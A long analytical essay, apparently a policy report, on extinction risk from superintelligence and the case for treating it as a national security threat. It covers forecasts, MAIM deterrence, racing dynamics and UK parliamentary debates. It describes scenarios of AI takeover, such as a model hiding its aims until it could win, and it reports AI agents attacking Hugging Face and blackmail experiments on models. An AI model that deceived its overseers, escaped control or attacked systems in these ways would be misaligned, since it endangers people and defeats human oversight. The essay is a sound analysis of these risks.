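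The order at the top of the list isn't firm. Dangerous capabilities, competition, and weapons and cyberattacks ranked highest by average severity, and all three scored 3.49 out of 5. The margin of error for weapons and cyberattacks runs from about 15 to 27.5 percent, which covers every figure in the middle column. The experts disagreed most about the probability of the catastrophic level, especially for risks such as misalignment that have no historical record. They were also all specialists in AI risk, and some had nominated themselves. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that such people may be more worried than other experts.

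The study can't show which of the three threats deserves priority, because one category combines cyberattacks with biological and other weapons, while "dangerous capabilities" covers both misuse and loss of control. The experts thought pragmatic measures would cut the catastrophic risk from weapons and cyberattacks by a little over two-fifths, and from misalignment by almost half. If measures would cut extinction risk by similar proportions, the assumption that a measure removes only one hundredth of the risk would be much too pessimistic. But the experts were judging whole packages of measures, which they may have imagined differently, and harms over five years that were well short of extinction.

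### How well forecasters have done

Forecasters' recent record gives some reason to discount the lowest estimates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions about AI with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

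Mathematics was the biggest surprise. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would first solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions with million-dollar rewards, in about 2054. The AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven, came in November 2026. Todd had given AI only a 7 percent chance of solving any of them by the end of 2027. Experts had also disagreed widely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a 2025 survey in which a quarter of them put the chance of such a solution by 2040 at 81 percent and another quarter put it at only 30 percent.

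Some forecasts have been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecast for the top 2025 score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, was 40 percent, and the best model reached 40.7. The largest miss was on Cybench, a test of hacking, where the forecast was about 20 percentage points too low. Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

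Superforecasters could have underestimated AI progress without greatly underestimating the risk of extinction, because extinction also requires that a superintelligence be misaligned, that people fail to stop it, and that everyone die as a result. Suppose, for illustration, that a forecaster reached 0.38 percent by giving superintelligence a 50 percent chance of arriving this century and a 0.76 percent chance of causing extinction if it did. If its arrival were certain, the total would rise only to 0.76 percent. For the total to reach 10 percent, the forecaster would also have to have underestimated the chance of extinction after arrival by a factor of 13. Faster progress likewise affects only some of the steps in Carlsmith's estimate.

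Faster progress could still raise the chance of failure at the later steps by leaving researchers less time to work on alignment, though it could also give them better AI tools for that work. The tournament's results suggest that a forecaster's short-term record reveals little about extinction risk. The experts expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the superforecasters expected it in 2035, but AI systems did so in 2025. When the Forecasting Research Institute scored the short-term questions that year, it found no clear relationship between participants' accuracy and their estimates of extinction risk.

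### Probabilities without a reference class

In 2024 the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can estimate a driver's chance of crashing from the records of similar drivers, called a *reference class*. An astronomer can calculate the chance of an asteroid strike from physics and observed orbits. There are no earlier AI-caused extinctions to compare with, and nobody has a theory for calculating the odds of one. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the published figures are guesses, even when they look precise.

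A good forecasting record doesn't solve the problem, they add, because scoring rules barely penalize errors about very rare events. A forecaster might say "1 percent" for events that really have a 0.01 percent chance. After 100 questions, probably none of the events will have happened, but that would be the result more than a third of the time even if 1 percent were right. It would take roughly 300 questions without an event to give anyone good reason to suspect a hundredfold exaggeration.

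The reference classes people suggest for AI give contradictory answers, and there is no neutral way to choose between them. Many species have died out after a more capable competitor arrived, which makes superintelligence look very dangerous. Humans have also invented thousands of powerful technologies without going extinct, which makes it look fairly safe.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* accepts that no objective probability is available but argues that expert judgement is still useful for making policy. A government can't avoid some judgement of this kind, because spending nothing on preventing extinction treats either the risk or the benefit of the spending as negligible. It only needs to judge whether the risk is above or below a threshold such as 0.3 percent, not give an exact figure. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that this judgement would also be a guess.

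They are right about the exact figures, and nobody should choose a policy because the risk is 10 percent rather than 5. But their objection applies equally to LeCun's figure of less than 0.01 percent, and it gives no reason to treat the risk as zero. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) points out that in an AI laboratory "10 percent" can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about something unprecedented. A listener who takes it for a measured failure rate, like that of an aircraft part, will misunderstand it.

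### When tiny chances take over

Expected values have another problem that better estimates wouldn't fix. In a short dialogue from 2009, Bostrom described a mugger who has forgotten his weapon. The mugger instead offers the philosopher Blaise Pascal a fantastic reward the next day if he hands over his wallet now. Pascal is almost sure the mugger is lying. But however small a chance Pascal gives the promise, the mugger can name a reward big enough to make the expected value favourable, so Pascal hands over his money.

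Counting 10 million billion future lives exposes governments to the same trick. Someone could claim that a project lowers extinction risk by one part in a billion, and nobody could check the claim. The project would then be expected to save 10 million lives, so it would outrank a vaccine certain to save a million children.

One response is to ignore any probability below some cut-off. In the eighteenth century the French naturalist Buffon proposed 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day, because men of that age don't worry about it. But whether a risk falls below the cut-off depends on how people divide it up. If a chemical plant has a 1 in 20,000 chance of exploding each day, its managers could ignore the danger every day, even though the chance over a year is about 1.8 percent.

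If extinction risk is anywhere near 5 or 10 percent, the case for taking it seriously doesn't depend on tiny probabilities. People insure their houses against much less likely events. The objection is stronger against individual measures. At the 0.3 percent threshold, a measure that removes one hundredth of the risk has only about a 1 in 33,000 chance of preventing extinction, which is below Buffon's cut-off. That alone doesn't justify rejecting the measure, since wearing a seat belt on a single journey is even less likely to save a life. But the benefit of seat belts is well established from millions of crashes, whereas the 1 in 33,000 figure comes from multiplying two guesses.

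### When waiting is dangerous

People usually respond to poor evidence by waiting for better evidence, but this works only if a disaster leaves others able to learn from it. Aviation became safe largely because investigators studied each crash and regulators changed the rules for later flights. Christiano expects people to "permanently lose control" of a superintelligence built without more robust alignment, according to Axios. If he is right, decisive evidence of the danger would come too late to act on.

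How much this matters depends on whether smaller failures come first. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a fatal takeover is 2 percent if governments do nothing, and that in three-quarters of those cases a clear warning would come first and governments would respond effectively. Waiting for the warning would then leave a risk of 0.5 percent, or 41 million expected deaths. The attack on Hugging Face shows that warnings can occur, but a model that hid its aims until it could win would give none.

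The argument against waiting can also be applied to almost any new technology, because someone can imagine it causing a final catastrophe. Before the first atomic test in 1945, physicists on the Manhattan Project considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone. They couldn't learn the answer by trying, but they calculated that the reaction would lose energy too quickly to sustain itself, and the test went ahead. Nobody can do a comparable calculation for superintelligence. That is a reason for more caution than the physicists needed, but it also means there is no obvious point at which precautions are sufficient.

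Delay can also lead to deaths. About 60 million people die each year. If a superintelligence under human control could prevent a tenth of those deaths, postponing it by a year would mean 6 million more deaths. If we count only people alive today, the delay would be worthwhile if it lowered extinction risk by more than about 0.07 percentage points (6 million ÷ 8.2 billion). If the risk is 10 percent, as Hubinger estimates, removing one hundredth of it would be more than enough to justify the delay. If the risk is 0.38 percent, as the superforecasters estimate, the delay would have to remove about a fifth of it.

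## What it means to treat superintelligence as a security threat

Governments rarely rank dangers by expected deaths alone. They treat some as national security threats, which brings in intelligence agencies, armed forces, secrecy and large budgets. Road accidents kill more than a million people a year, far more than terrorism does, but governments don't treat them as a security threat. One reason is that terrorists, unlike careless drivers, intend to kill people. Superintelligence is harder to classify by intent.

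### An adversary that doesn't exist yet

In security studies, a *threat* usually means an actor with both the capability and the intent to do harm. In 1958 the political scientist J. David Singer described a state's perception of a threat as estimated capability multiplied by estimated intent, so if either is zero, the perceived threat is zero. France could destroy London with nuclear weapons, but British planners don't worry about this because France has no wish to do it. A *hazard*, such as an earthquake or a flood, does harm without intent.

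Superintelligence currently has neither capabilities nor intentions, since nobody has built one. Intelligence agencies do watch for weapons that don't exist yet, as American agencies have done for decades with Iran's nuclear programme, but in that case they can study the hostility of an existing government. The companies trying to build superintelligence want customers and have no hostile plan for a spy to discover. For now, superintelligence is more like a dam that engineers plan to build above a town, where the danger is that they will design or build it badly.

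A misaligned superintelligence might harm people without any ill will, as San Francisco's builders harmed the Xerces blue butterfly. Judged by motive alone, it would be a hazard, like a flood. Unlike a flood, however, it could search for weak points in people's defences and notice when they start repairing them, so defenders would have to plan as they do against an enemy.

A superintelligence would in some ways resemble a hostile state. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that the arguments for expecting AI to seek power resemble neorealism, a theory of international relations in which states pursue power whatever their ideology because power helps them survive. People and an AI could also fall into a *security dilemma*, in which each side's efforts to protect itself alarm the other. If people fear a takeover and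 the AI expects them to shut it down, each has a reason to strike first, even if both would rather cooperate.

An escaped superintelligence may be harder to deter than a state, because its goals might not depend on anything people could threaten to take away. The threat is also harder to assess, because analysts can count a state's missiles and study its past wars but have no comparable record for a superintelligence.

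### MI5, ControlAI and the House of Lords

In October 2025 Ken McCallum, director general of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, used his annual speech to warn of a danger outside the agency's usual work. A House of Lords Library briefing quotes his warning about "non-human, autonomous AI systems which may evade human oversight and control". He called these potential future risks and said he wasn't forecasting a Hollywood film. He added that AI might never mean people harm but that it would be reckless to ignore its potential to cause it, so he was in effect warning about a hazard rather than a hostile actor.

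ControlAI, a campaigning non-profit in London, is less cautious. Its *Campaign Statement* says that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security", but doesn't explain how. It also cites scientists' and company leaders' warnings of extinction, and asks the British government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI systems.

More than 100 British parliamentarians support the statement, from John McDonnell, on the left of the Labour Party, to the Conservative Sir Desmond Swayne. They include a former AI minister, Viscount Camrose, and a former defence secretary, Lord Browne of Ladyton. Such broad support is unusual, but the wording makes it easier to get, because someone who worries only about AI-enabled hacking could agree that superintelligence would "compromise" security without expecting human extinction.

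The House of Lords discussed the subject three times in January 2026. On 8 January, Lord Fairfax of Cameron opened a debate on McCallum's warning. He asked the government to recognise publicly that superintelligence poses an extinction threat, prevent its development in Britain and champion an international ban (Hansard, 2026). Three weeks later, in a debate on an international moratorium, Baroness Foster asked the minister to formally acknowledge extinction risk as "a national security priority" (Hansard, 2026). Fairfax, Foster and Lord Hunt, who opened the later debate, all thanked ControlAI for its support. The debates are therefore better evidence of the campaign's reach than of many politicians independently reaching the same conclusion.

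Other peers used "security" to mean something else. Baroness Kidron worried about Britain's dependence on American companies and cited a new £240 million defence contract with Palantir. She thought AI will escape human control because people have designed systems in which nobody is responsible, not because it suddenly becomes clever. Baroness Bennett doubted that today's methods lead to human-level AI. She was more concerned about relying on AI for jobs such as flood warnings, since a power cut could disable it, and cited a blackout that had just hit 45,000 households in Berlin.

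In February 2025, the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would concentrate on dangers such as weapons and cyberattacks, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Lord Clement-Jones objected to the word "security", complaining that the government had muddled two distinct concepts. In this case, calling the subject "security" gave some harms more attention partly by dropping others.

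Ministers did not dismiss the danger, but they did not accept the label of extinction threat. Lord Leong said on 8 January that advanced AI had become relevant to national security, but that McCallum's warning was about responsibility, not panic or science fiction. On 26 January, according to Hansard, Baroness Lloyd answered that people still disagree about what superintelligence is and whether anyone can achieve it. In the moratorium debate, she did not address the moratorium or Foster's request, and instead described the AI Security Institute's work. She said the institute had tested more than 30 models, was tracking abilities that could help AI evade human control, and was sharing its evidence with the Home Office and the National Cyber Security Centre.

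Hunt had called the debate to argue for restraint on security grounds, but Lloyd ended it with a security argument for building more AI, saying that Britain's ambition to lead in developing and deploying it was "the way that will keep us safest of all". In February, Leong promised to legislate "where necessary" while keeping the country competitive (Hansard, *AI Superintelligence Debate*, 2026).

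Ministers want existing regulators to control most AI "at the point of use", for example when a hospital adopts a diagnostic tool. This leaves a gap before deployment, which matters more for loss of control than for most other risks. OpenAI was still testing the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, so rules about their use in hospitals or banks would have come too late.

### What official threat assessments include

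The 2026 Annual Threat Assessment (U.S. Intelligence Community, 2026) concentrates on "the most direct, serious threats" to the country, primarily over the next year. Its top concerns for the American homeland are organised crime, drugs, migration, Islamist terrorism, competition between major powers, and weapons of mass destruction. AI shares a two-page chapter with quantum computing in a report of more than 30 pages.

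In that chapter the agencies call AI a "defining technology for the 21st century", name China as the most capable competitor, and note that armies have already used AI to help choose targets. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) observes that the agencies treat AI less as an actor than as a force shaping the threats from countries and terrorists. They give it more prominence than in the two previous years, but mainly because of how it helps America's human adversaries.

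The one-year window explains part of this. Fentanyl and other synthetic opioids killed more than 38,000 Americans in the year to September 2025, and a danger that may arrive in 2030 will get less attention than that in a forecast for the coming year. But the agencies do look further ahead when they can quantify a threat. Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, told senators that the number of missiles threatening the American homeland would grow from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035, according to ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026).

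Gabbard came closer to McCallum's warning in one sentence of the same speech, which treated the machine itself as a potential adversary. She said humans must remain in control of "machines that may threaten to autonomously violate the interests of the American people", then moved directly to the subject of China.

RAND's 2024 *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, written for the US Department of Homeland Security, considers AI alongside nuclear war, pandemics, severe climate change, asteroids and supervolcanoes. It presents AI mainly as something that makes other dangers worse. For example, AI could help someone make a biological weapon or add to confusion in a nuclear crisis.

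That is a fair description of misuse, where a person supplies the intent and AI adds capability. It works less well for loss of control, because a multiplier needs another danger to multiply. Nobody at OpenAI wanted to attack Hugging Face, so its agents had no human hostility to amplify. Both assessments came out before that attack, and a new edition might describe AI differently.

### Deterrence by sabotage

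*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the AI data company Scale AI, is the most detailed attempt to apply traditional security thinking to superintelligence. It identifies three threats to a country: rival states, "rogue actors" such as terrorists, and AI systems outside human control. Its main proposal is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), modelled on mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return.

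Their argument has four steps:

1. A country's bid for superintelligence endangers its rivals however it turns out. If the country loses control of the AI, everyone is at risk. If it keeps control, it may become as overwhelming to other countries as the conquistadors were to the Aztecs.
2. The rivals will find out. The project needs enormous data centres, which satellites can see, and hundreds of researchers, on whom other governments can spy.
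3. The rivals can stop it. They can secretly corrupt the training, openly attack the computers or the power supply by hacking, or as a last resort bomb the data centre.
4. Every country knows this, so none of them makes the attempt.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that if a country buried its data centre to protect its project, construction could take three to five times as long as on the surface and cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and rivals could sabotage the site before it was finished. They expect the resulting stalemate to postpone superintelligence without lengthy treaty negotiations. They doubt that a voluntary moratorium would work, because armies want the abilities it would forbid and nobody could verify that they had stopped developing them.

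The first step is persuasive because it holds whether alignment proves easy or hard. But it works only if governments believe superintelligence is possible and near, and Rendall and colleagues think many policymakers will dismiss the idea as science fiction. The paper claims MAIM "already describes the strategic picture". Hendrycks was more careful later that month in a podcast interview, *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025). He said he was describing where the world might be later, and wasn't suggesting that Chinese officials already thought this way. The threat of sabotage can't deter anyone until they do.

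Detection is hard because satellite images can show a data centre but not whether its chips are answering customers' questions or training a superintelligence. Hendrycks argues that spies could find out, and that one unknown flaw in Slack, an office messaging service, would expose the internal discussions of several leading American companies. He advises against making the companies completely secure against foreign governments, because rivals who can see each other's work have less to fear. He cites as a precedent the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries inspect one another from the air.

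His examples mostly concern what China could learn about American projects. He wants the US to improve its own spying, but gives less reason to think it could learn as much about a secret Chinese project. This advice is also in tension with the paper's plan to keep powerful models away from terrorists, because a company that leaves itself open to Chinese spies may be open to criminals too.

It is also unclear what should trigger an attack. Countries move towards superintelligence gradually, without a signal as unmistakable as a missile launch. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that a country will start an "intelligence recursion", their term for recursive self-improvement with no people involved. METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that AI is already speeding up research there, although people are still involved. A rival that waited for complete automation might act too late, but if it acted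 now, it would be attacking a company for doing ordinary business.

Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to make their red lines and likely responses clear in advance. They also suggest inspections, perhaps by AI systems that would report only whether a data centre was obeying the rules. Inspections would help, but countries would have to agree on the rules and let the inspectors in, so MAIM would start to depend on the kind of agreement it was supposed to make unnecessary.

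Critics worry most about escalation, because the two leading AI powers, the US and China, both have nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either going to war to stop the other from doing something that looks harmless. They add that this could change if one side were visibly about to gain a decisive advantage, and point out that the US risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. Hendrycks thinks rivals would not need to bomb a data centre, because they could disable the power plant that supplies it. He and his co-authors also recommend building data centres far from cities, so that an attack would do less harm to civilians.

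Secret sabotage carries the least risk of war, but it is a poor deterrent. Training runs often go wrong on their own, which the paper counts as an advantage because it gives saboteurs cover. But a company that blames a bug will fix it and try again. Sabotage can deter further attempts only if the victim recognises it, and then it is much more likely to start a war.

The nuclear analogy is also weak because a country that starts a nuclear war may lose its cities, while one whose AI project is sabotaged under MAIM loses only the project. Suppose a government values world dominance at ten times what it would spend pursuing it, and would lose no more than that investment if sabotaged. The attempt is then worth making unless rivals have more than a 90 percent chance of stopping it. If the government values dominance at a hundred times the investment, that threshold rises to 99 percent. Threats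 of wider retaliation would lower these thresholds but increase the risk of war. MAIM might well delay superintelligence by wrecking some attempts, but it is unlikely to be as reliable as nuclear deterrence.

### Terrorists want plagues, great powers want dominance

In the same interview, Hendrycks explained why he would treat biological weapons and superintelligence differently. An AI with expert knowledge of virology would be very dangerous in the hands of rogue actors but "less interesting" to a superpower, which already has nuclear weapons and whose own people could catch a contagious disease it released. Terrorists lack nuclear weapons, and Hendrycks calls biological and chemical weapons "poor man's atom bombs". The great powers therefore share an interest in keeping these abilities away from terrorists, and they have cooperated before, on the treaty that bans biological weapons.

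Superintelligence would set the great powers against one another. It might locate an enemy's nuclear submarines, which are hard to destroy because nobody can find them, or design an effective missile defence. A country with both could launch a nuclear attack without fearing retaliation. According to Rendall and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon doubts this and thinks countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligence's efforts. Rendall and colleagues reply that a mistaken fear of a first strike could still make governments quicker to fire in a crisis.

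The resulting policies fit Singer's formula well. Other countries can't easily take away a great power's capability, so deterrence aims to change its intent. A terrorist's intent is harder to change, so Hendrycks and colleagues would restrict capability by keeping advanced chips and dangerous models from terrorists, as governments already try to do with uranium.

Neither policy does much about an AI that has already escaped, because it already has the capability and threats may not deter it. The paper recommends close monitoring of any AI that automates AI research, but it also describes losing control of a full-speed intelligence recursion as "highly likely and the default", even with the best existing safeguards. In practice, the protection it proposes against an uncontrolled superintelligence is mostly for each country to stop others from building one, and to accept that they will do the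 same to it.

### National security as a reason to hurry

The people most determined to build AI quickly also appeal to national security. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and his administration's promise to dismantle regulations it thinks stand in the way.

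Lord Markham made a similar case in the moratorium debate. He accepted that superintelligence could be dangerous but was more worried that North Korea or al-Qaeda would build one first while the West held back. He assumed that a superintelligence would need far fewer resources than a nuclear weapon and be much easier to hide. This assumption looks wrong for current methods, which depend on some of the world's largest data centres. Al-Qaeda could more plausibly steal a superintelligence than build one, in which case a Western project would add to the danger. China is a more realistic rival, although Rendall and colleagues think it does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

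We can illustrate what the argument for racing depends on with some invented numbers. Suppose that if neither country races, America has a 60 percent chance of building superintelligence first, and whichever country builds it first has a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. If only America races, its chance of being first rises to 80 percent, but the chance of losing control rises to 25 percent because everyone is more rushed. If both race, America's chance of being first falls back to 60 percent, and the chance of losing control stays at 25 percent.

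| | America keeps control | China keeps control | Nobody keeps control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 54% | 36% | 10% |
| Only America races | 60% | 15% | 25% |
| Both race | 45% | 30% | 25% |

An American president who thought a Chinese victory was as bad as losing control would choose to race alone, because that lowers the total chance of a bad outcome from 46 to 40 percent. One who thought losing control was more than 1.4 times as bad as a Chinese victory would prefer that neither country raced. But America may not be able to race alone, because China may respond by speeding up too. In that security dilemma, each country would be less likely to end up controlling a superintelligence than if neither had raced.

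Trump is right that falling behind a rival can be dangerous, but his slogan leaves out the possibility that nobody wins. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that leaders will ignore it too. They recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and think that a government desperate not to lose might accept a risk of more than 10 percent of that outcome. By contrast, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable chance of the first atomic test igniting the atmosphere at three in a million.

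### Exceptional measures

Calling something a security threat can also change what people will let a government do about it. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde called this process *securitization* in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). Someone with influence declares that something people value, such as the nation, faces an existential threat. If the audience accepts this, the government can take measures that it couldn't justify in ordinary politics. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, for instance, Congress took about six weeks to pass the Patriot Act, which greatly expanded the government's surveillance powers.

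By this definition, Fairfax and Foster tried to securitize superintelligence and failed, because ministers didn't adopt their description of it. Others have proposed severe exceptional measures. In 2023 Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre with an air strike. MAIM includes the same option. Bostrom, in a thought experiment about easily made nuclear weapons, considered policing on a scale that no democracy now accepts.

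Critics of the security framing use the theory to warn that emergency powers outlast emergencies, and that secrecy keeps outsiders from checking whether the danger is real. They also warn that campaigners can't control what happens once a government accepts their language. If a campaigner says that superintelligence threatens humanity, meaning that nobody should build it, a general may conclude that it is an enormously powerful weapon and that his own country must have it first.

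History gives this last worry some support. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy, and many scientists argued that the bomb endangered everyone. Each superpower decided the other side's bomb was the greater danger, and the talks collapsed. The political scientist Nathan Sears studied this and other attempts to make great powers treat a danger as a threat to all humanity, and found that rivalry between those powers was a major reason the attempts failed. Hunt and others in the Lords instead cited the Chemical Weapons Convention, which nearly every country has joined. But most armies thought chemical weapons had limited use by the time they gave them up, and few people would say that about superintelligence.

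In securitization theory, Buzan and his colleagues set out to explain how people come to treat an issue as a threat, whether or not it is one, so the theory can't settle whether superintelligence is dangerous. Governments have taken exceptional measures against both real and imaginary dangers. People can also appeal to security without demanding such measures. In its statement, for example, ControlAI uses the language of an emergency but asks for a law that Parliament could debate, amend and later repeal.

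## Who thinks which risk should drive policy, and why

When the House of Lords debated superintelligence, ControlAI's supporters asked for restraint, while ministers talked about testing and competitiveness. Few on either side would deny that criminals can misuse AI or that a superintelligence could be dangerous. They disagree about which danger the law should address first, and that choice affects what governments regulate and how long they think they can wait to act.

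### Superintelligence first

MIRI and ControlAI want policy to focus on superintelligence because they think it is the one disaster people couldn't recover from. Policy designed to stop hackers and bioterrorists could fully succeed without reducing that danger.

In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, Soares responds to people who fear extinction but talk to officials about job losses or chatbot-assisted terrorists because those subjects sound more respectable. He thinks listeners notice when people argue for a cause they privately consider secondary. He and Yudkowsky have watched acquaintances in policy raise concerns about bioterrorism for years, and as far as they can tell, this has achieved nothing that would prevent superintelligence. Soares also thinks there is no need to avoid mentioning extinction. He recalls a dinner where guests raised the danger of AI-assisted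 terrorists, and an elected official replied that he was more afraid of self-improving AI that could wipe out humanity and might exist within three years.

One unnamed official isn't much evidence, especially when a campaigner picked the anecdote. Former national security officials' praise for MIRI's book is somewhat better evidence, because they put their names to it. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, doubted that AI was on course to cause human extinction but favoured "prudent steps" against the worst outcomes. A government could take the same view and put superintelligence first without believing MIRI's figure of more than 90 percent.

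The main objection to shutting AI down is that people would lose its benefits even if the fear of extinction proved wrong. Vermeer, the RAND scientist who studied whether AI could kill everyone, writes in Scientific American that a shutdown makes sense only if people don't care much about those benefits, and they do care. Supporters can reply that a ban on superintelligence would still allow bounded systems like those Drexler described, which might deliver most of the benefits. Soares wrote in 2025 that the heads of AI companies thought AI could outperform human AI researchers within one to four years, and that no policymaker knew them to be wrong.

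That is a good reason to start work on superintelligence now, but it doesn't show that governments should postpone work on the other threats. Soares doesn't claim that it does. He calls bioterrorism and job loss real problems and accepts that the solutions overlap a little.

### Demonstrated threats first

Vermeer would rather act on dangers that people already understand. He wants fewer nuclear weapons, limits on the most powerful greenhouse gases and better surveillance for pandemics, all of which could save lives whether or not an AI ever tried to harm people. He also supports research on AI safety, because the practices that might prevent extinction would also reduce smaller, more certain harms.

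Officials can check whether policies against cyber and biological threats work. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre can find out how many hospitals have installed a patch, and public health agencies can measure how quickly they detect a new virus, but nobody can count the AI takeovers a policy prevented. Greg Notch's complaint that Amodei's botnet forecast skipped steps matters for a similar reason, because defenders can't block a step that nobody has described.

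Some people who share these priorities also have a moral reason. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, Franzen (2026) is less worried about AI wiping out humanity than about people using it to oppress and kill one another.

Evidence can change faster than the policy based on it. In July 2025, Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* advised policymakers to spend most of their time on more urgent risks than extinction. It cited a survey in which 76 percent of 475 AI researchers thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce general intelligence. It also found "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even as well as an ordinary human technician, and concluded that there was plenty of time to work on alignment. Fifteen months later, METR's assessment of Anthropic suggested that research done by AI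 had helped to roughly double the pace of progress there.

The commentary's forecast was wrong, but its advice to study misalignment in existing models, partly for possible clues about more capable ones, has held up better. Anthropic's experiments on blackmail and ethical training are examples of such research.

Someone who wants to start with demonstrated threats can also reply that the list of such threats should grow. Loss of control gained a small documented example when agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Artificial Intelligence Is Facing a Crisis of Control* already describes weapons in the hands of malicious people and models that deceive their developers as two dimensions of one crisis. But updating the list protects people only if a survivable failure happens before a fatal one.

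### Resilience first

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the Princeton computer scientists who reject estimates of extinction risk, set out a third position in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They argue that AI is a tool people can and should keep under control, and that doing so requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. They don't mean that AI is unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies. They consider superintelligence, as people usually imagine it, an incoherent idea.

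Their argument depends on how technologies spread. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people adopt them, and organisations slowly restructure around them, and each stage can happen only so fast. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity barely raised measured productivity, because factories gained little until their owners redesigned them around production lines. Similarly, a survey in August 2024 found that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but their use amounted to only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

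AI adoption is even slower where mistakes are dangerous. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, a sign that came too late to help warn the doctor.

Slow adoption by businesses doesn't protect anyone from criminals, who can use AI in an attack without the reorganisation a factory needs. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge this in their 2026 follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in response to the journalist Derek Thompson. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), Thompson accepted their view of the labour market but thought AI's dangers were abnormal enough to justify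 extraordinary government action, such as stopping companies from selling some products.

Kapoor and Narayanan favor *resilience*, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it, over *nonproliferation*, which means keeping dangerous capabilities from spreading. Freely downloadable models are only months behind the best closed ones, so Kapoor and Narayanan think a government serious about nonproliferation would have to keep adding restrictions. It might begin by licensing new models, then restrict open ones, and eventually control what researchers can publish. Governments tend to keep such powers, and the next powerful technology would bring demands for more.

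They draw on the history of encryption, software that scrambles messages so that outsiders can't read them. The US government once restricted its export and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. Courts and later administrations rolled back the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. A ban would have been a serious mistake. The example is less helpful for judging AI that can act by itself, which encryption software cannot do.

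Kapoor and Narayanan concede that resilience is politically difficult because it requires legislation, funding and cooperation between many agencies. They say the US federal government is not known for being good at such things, and they call its record on resilience so far "underwhelming". They still prefer fixing ordinary policymaking to a ban, because a ban depends on a single chokepoint and could fail if one discovery made models cheaper to train.

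Gabe and Shimi (2026), in *The Destabilising Effect of Technology*, doubt that society can adapt in time. They argue that people find destructive uses for a technology before constructive ones, because destroying is easier than building, and that institutions can no longer consistently absorb the shock. Their examples include social media and junk food, which harmed people who wanted to use them. Patching a hospital's computers may be easier than changing what people enjoy, so these examples don't show that resilience to attacks will fail. A bigger problem is that resilience assumes people will still be in charge afterwards, and backups wouldn't restore a government after an AI takeover.

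### How "normal technology" fared in 2026

The economic half of the theory held up well. In May 2026 Thompson noted that growth was still average, unemployment was still below 5 percent, and employment was rising even in jobs that had looked vulnerable to AI. The attacks also fit the case for resilience, because the British officials who reported a sharp rise in AI-assisted hacking found that attackers were using weaknesses defenders already knew about.

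Progress in mathematics was much faster than most experts had expected, but this doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor, who always separated what AI can do from what it changes. The attack on Hugging Face by AI agents did little damage, but it is a direct counterexample to their argument about risk. In *AI as Normal Technology* they wrote that risks come mainly from deploying AI, not developing it, so the speed of technical progress isn't directly relevant. But no customer had adopted the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so the caution of institutions adopting AI did not protect the victim.

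Kapoor and Narayanan's reassurance about hacking is also weaker than it looks. They point out that automated tools have for years been better than people at finding software flaws, and that defenders adapted without extraordinary laws. But those tools mostly found flaws, whereas the new models also write code to exploit them. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that AI might upset the balance between attackers and defenders, and that schools, hospitals and power grids will be at real risk.

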